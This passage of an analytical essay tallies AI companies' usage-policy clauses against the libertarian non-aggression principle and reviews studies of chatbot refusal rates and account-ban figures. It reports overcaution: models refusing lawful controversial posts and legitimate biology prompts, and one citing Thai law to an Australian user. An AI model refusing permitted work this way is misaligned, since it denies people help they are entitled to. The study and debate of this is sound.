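The same rules give these totals for all four companies.

| Company | Keep | Drop | Mixed | Disputed | Own terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 32 | 17 | 9 | 8 | 88 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 27 |
| All four | 39 | 55 | 37 | 23 | 12 | 166 |

Applying the principle would keep 30% of Google's clauses, 25% of Anthropic's, 23% of OpenAI's and 15% of Meta's. The combined row is less useful because it is weighted towards Anthropic, which wrote more than half of the 166 clauses.

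Meta's total includes the last clause in the Llama 4 policy, which bans using the model with third-party tools designed for unlawful content or conduct. The clause also bans passing off those tools' outputs as Meta's. It is mixed for the same reason as the general bans on crime.

Llama 3's policy lacks two of these bans and has 25 clauses. The same clauses are kept and dropped as in Llama 4's policy, 13 are ambiguous, and none are about Meta's own terms.

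The next table groups the clauses by subject. Each cell gives the number of keeps, drops and ambiguous clauses, in that order.

| Kind of clause | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, weapons and infrastructure | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 5 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| Hacking, fraud, spam and intellectual property | 2 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 10 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 4 |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
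| Sexual content and child abuse | 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Self-harm, drugs, gambling, advice and crime in general | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 4 / 3 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| False statements, elections and undisclosed AI | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 12 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Privacy, surveillance and automated decisions | 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 2 | 2 / 3 / 7 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

OpenAI has zero keeps in the second row partly because of how its policy happens to be worded. Its ban on breaking into systems also covers destroying property, so it appears in the first row.

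None of the companies' clauses on hate and harassment, or on self-harm, drugs and gambling, is sorted as "keep". The harassment clauses cover real threats, and a ban on those would be sorted as "keep" if the companies listed it separately, whereas a gambling ban doesn't cover threats at all.

### What the dropped clauses are for

A clause that isn't about force isn't necessarily about offence. The 55 dropped clauses fall into six groups by their most likely purpose.

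| Likely purpose | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 17 |
| Fair procedure, equal treatment and privacy | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Offence | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Paternalism | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Precaution against dangerous things | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Obedience to the law | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Only ten of the 166 clauses (6%) rest on offence. Another six ambiguous clauses rest partly on it: two harassment clauses from Anthropic, one from each of the other three companies, and Anthropic's ban on promoting hateful behaviour. Including these brings the share to about 10%. Truthfulness is the largest group, mainly because Anthropic has so many rules about misleading people.

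Companies rarely explain individual clauses, so some of these labels are guesses. Anthropic's ban on cruelty toward models counts as offence here, but a company that thought its models might suffer would call it protection. Anthropic's clause on body ideals counts as paternalism, though part of it bans shaming people. The two drug clauses are in different groups because Anthropic bans only illegal dealing, which suggests a concern with the law, while Meta lists drugs among activities that risk death or bodily harm.

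Moving a few of these clauses between groups would change the order of the middle groups, but offence still would not be the main reason clauses are dropped. A company that adopted the non-aggression principle would lose its rules about rude and explicit content, as well as those about fake grassroots campaigns, software that rejects job applicants, and guns.

### How far the totals move

Ambiguous clauses make up between 30% and 52% of each policy, so the results depend heavily on how they are counted. The table shows how many clauses the principle would keep if the disputed ones were counted as keeps, and then if the mixed ones were too.

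| Company | As sorted | With disputed clauses | With all ambiguous clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) | 13 (65%) |
| OpenAI | 7 (23%) | 14 (45%) | 20 (65%) |
| Anthropic | 22 (25%) | 31 (35%) | 48 (55%) |
| Meta | 4 (15%) | 9 (33%) | 18 (67%) |

Meta moves from the lowest share to the highest, so ranking the companies by these numbers is pointless. The shift occurs because Meta's policy puts many kinds of conduct into single clauses, such as "self-harm or harm to others", not because the policy is unusually peaceful or violent.

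The last column is also an upper limit that hardly any libertarian would reach. Somebody who accepts a minimal state would probably keep the ban on interfering with military bases, but would let police use facial recognition to identify a kidnapper in a public square. A follower of Kinsella would keep the bans on spam and drop most of the bans on copying. Both would settle some disputed clauses one way and some the other.

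However generously a libertarian treats the ambiguous clauses, the non-aggression principle gives no grounds for about 30% of the clauses in Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's policies, or for 36% of those in Anthropic's.

Accepting Child's argument that fraud isn't aggression would change the totals surprisingly little. Google's fraud clause would move from keep to drop, leaving Google with five keeps. Anthropic's clause on fraudulent products would also move to drop, and its clause on scams would become mixed because it also covers extortion and malware. Anthropic would then have 20 keeps. OpenAI's and Meta's totals would stay the same because their fraud clauses are already mixed.

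How a company divides its text into bullets matters more. Anthropic's policy has eight clauses on breaking into computer systems, all of them keeps. If Anthropic merged them into one, as Meta does, its share of keeps would fall from 25% to 19% (15 of 81 clauses), even though the policy would forbid the same things. OpenAI has four overlapping clauses on the sexual abuse of children, and merging them would cut its share from 23% to 14%.

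Merging clauses can also lower the number of drops. Anthropic's policy has six clauses on deceptive campaigns and four on explicit sex. If it had one clause for each subject, it would have 24 drops instead of 32.

Splitting a clause makes it easier to sort but may barely change the shares. If Google gave harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse and insults a clause each, intimidation would become a keep and insults a drop. The other three would stay mixed, since each can include both threats and mere unkindness. Google would then have seven keeps out of 24 clauses, or 29% instead of 30%.

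### The company's own terms

Twelve clauses protect the companies' services. Anthropic has eight, OpenAI two, and Google and Meta one each. They cover acts such as evading safeguards, testing a model's safety without permission, opening duplicate accounts, reselling access and training other models. A libertarian can defend most of them as conditions an owner sets for using its computers, whether or not the user has harmed anyone else.

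If Anthropic bans a man and he signs up again in his sister's name, he is using servers whose owner has told him to stay out, much as a customer thrown out of a pub trespasses if he returns in disguise. A reseller who runs 50 customers' requests through one personal subscription is also using the servers in a way the owner never agreed to. Google's ban on getting round its filters follows the same reasoning, because permission to ask the model for a recipe doesn't include permission to bypass its restrictions.

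One of Anthropic's eight clauses bans stolen and fraudulent payment methods. It would be at least partly a keep under the four questions, because someone who pays with a stolen card takes money from the cardholder, but it is in this group because it mainly protects Anthropic's income.

The bans on training rival models are harder to defend as protection of property. OpenAI forbids people to use its models or their outputs to produce training material for "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own products. The ban covers grading answers as well as writing them. A start-up breaks the rule if it has an OpenAI model score its chatbot's answers and then trains the chatbot on the scores, or if it prepares the scores for another company without training anything itself.

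The start-up accepted the terms, so OpenAI may close its account. Suppose the scores then end up in a public dataset and a second company trains on them. On Kinsella's view, that company has done nothing wrong, because it made no agreement with OpenAI and nobody owns information. Rothbard's mousetrap argument implies the opposite, because the start-up never had the right to use the scores for a rival model and so couldn't pass that right on.

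OpenAI says the rule is for safety, because training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That danger is real, but the rule doesn't quite match it, since a competitor with excellent safeguards needs an exception from OpenAI while a careless developer whose model doesn't compete with OpenAI's needs none. The wording fits a wish to limit competition at least as well as it fits a concern for safety. The non-aggression principle allows that motive, since a company may refuse to help its rivals.

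Anthropic's wording is broader because it forbids using outputs to train "an AI model" without permission, which would include a small program that a dentist trains to sort her email. OpenAI's training rules are not among its 31 clauses. Counting each lowest-level prohibition in those rules would add at least four clauses to the count for OpenAI's own terms.

Meta's clause has to rest on the licence, because a hobbyist who retrains Llama 4 at home to stop it refusing requests does not trespass on anyone's computer.

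### Clauses and refusals

A topic's share of clauses can differ from its share of refusals. Anthropic's four clauses on explicit sex make up about 5% of its list, but they could account for far more or far less than 5% of refusals, depending on how many users ask for erotica.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has compared what companies' policies forbid with what their models refuse. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, reviewed the policies of six chatbots against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty doesn't bind companies, but it gives a test for limits on speech, which must be clear, serve one of a few listed aims and go no further than necessary.

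The aims include protecting reputations, public health and morals, so the treaty allows many restrictions that Rothbard would reject. The six policies still failed, because none clearly defined misinformation and the harm it might do, and none specified which groups its ban on hate speech protected. The two researchers also argued that such bans should be narrower for chatbots than for social media, since a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked.

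They then gave five of the chatbots 28 prompts, 10 requesting the arguments behind a controversial view and 18 requesting a Facebook post defending one. Claude refused 64% of the prompts, Google's Gemini and Inflection's Pi 54% each, ChatGPT 29% and AI21 Labs' chatbot 7%. Four of the five would write a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments but not a post against it.

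ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts. Given the same prompts, OpenAI's tool for checking whether content complies with its policies flagged only one. The test was small, but it suggests that most of the refusals came from the model's training and not from the written rules.

A larger study, *"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), gave 64 prompts to each of eight models, 512 in all, in August and September 2025. Every prompt was lawful but controversial, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, the origin of COVID-19 and the status of Taiwan. An answer counted as a refusal if it rejected or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments. These refusal rates are calculated from the study's published acceptance rates.

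| Company and model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Mistral AI, Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

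Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all become more permissive since 2024, though the larger set of prompts makes the comparison rough. The researchers sent each prompt only once and only in English, and companies have since released newer models.

The wording of a policy was a poor guide to how often a company's models refused. xAI was the only company without rules on hate speech or disinformation, and its Grok 4 refused nothing. But Meta had rules on both and refused almost nothing. Google, whose ban on "hatred or hate speech" defines neither term, refused a third as often as Anthropic, which gave more detail about what it prohibited.

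Claude Sonnet 4 explained every controversial view when asked for the arguments but refused to write two-fifths of the posts. The non-aggression principle treats the two requests alike, because neither an explanation nor a post uses force. A company might distinguish them because other people will read the post, a reason closer to Waldron's concern with public speech.

Refusal rates can also miss cases where a model answers but doesn't write what the user asked for. In a companion chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) drew opinion questions from news headlines and asked models to write posts answering yes or no. They found no outright refusals, but when they asked for a "no" post on any of 19 issues, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time.

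### Newer tests

In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks criticising the authorities in places where people can criticise the government freely, such as Chile and Japan. The rate was 34% for places that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

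The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so Thai law applied in neither place. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer against the Thai king and cited Thailand's law against insulting him. Anthropic's clause on obeying the law refers to the user's jurisdiction, and none of the four policies requires an Australian to obey Thai law. The Board couldn't determine the cause and warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable. The models may have learned the pattern from their training data without anyone intending it.

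Models fail to comply much more often in tests that use plainly harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), they failed to comply with about 95% of requests about violent crimes, 92% about sex-related crimes and 91% about suicide and self-harm. The figure was 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions.

These rates don't match which rules the principle would keep or drop. It would keep the ban on help with violence and drop most of the ban on help with suicide, yet the models resisted both almost equally. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the requests about indiscriminate weapons, one of the clearest cases for a ban under the principle. But each model was tested on only about 200 requests across 14 categories, so the rate for one model in one category may be based on only a dozen or so requests.

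Refusal rates can vary widely with the choice of prompts. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) gave six models 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of which were restricted. The models refused 0.07% of the 40,800 requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 30% of prompts about biological research. Individual models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%, and three models refused more than half of the requests designed to be legitimate. For a biologist, the choice of model may therefore matter much more than the wording of the usage policy's weapons clause.

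### Enforcement

Companies can also punish users after the fact, but few figures on this are public. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the six months before that (Anthropic, 2026).

These totals don't show how many people used Claude for fraud or violence, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by clause. They also include bans for breaching its terms of service, and Anthropic's help page lists opening an account from an unsupported country as one reason for a ban. An unknown share of the 11.4 million therefore broke only the company's own terms. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700 of them, or 3%.

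Anthropic could probably publish more detail, because its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that it runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that detects a particular kind of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar mixture of automated detection, user reports and human review. OpenAI also describes individual cases. Reuters reported that the accounts OpenAI had banned included some used for romance scams, for posing as law firms and American officials, and for a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The scams are aggression, while the smear campaign may be only lies. But OpenAI chooses which cases to describe, so they don't show how common each kind is.

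Child sexual abuse material is the one subject on which both companies publish totals. American companies report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 613 items in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second.

Part of Anthropic's increase may reflect better detection. In the first half of 2025 it described a system that compared uploaded images with known abuse material, and by the second half it had added classifiers, which can also recognise new images. ChatGPT has a huge user base and the two companies may search differently, so OpenAI's much larger number doesn't show that its users are worse.
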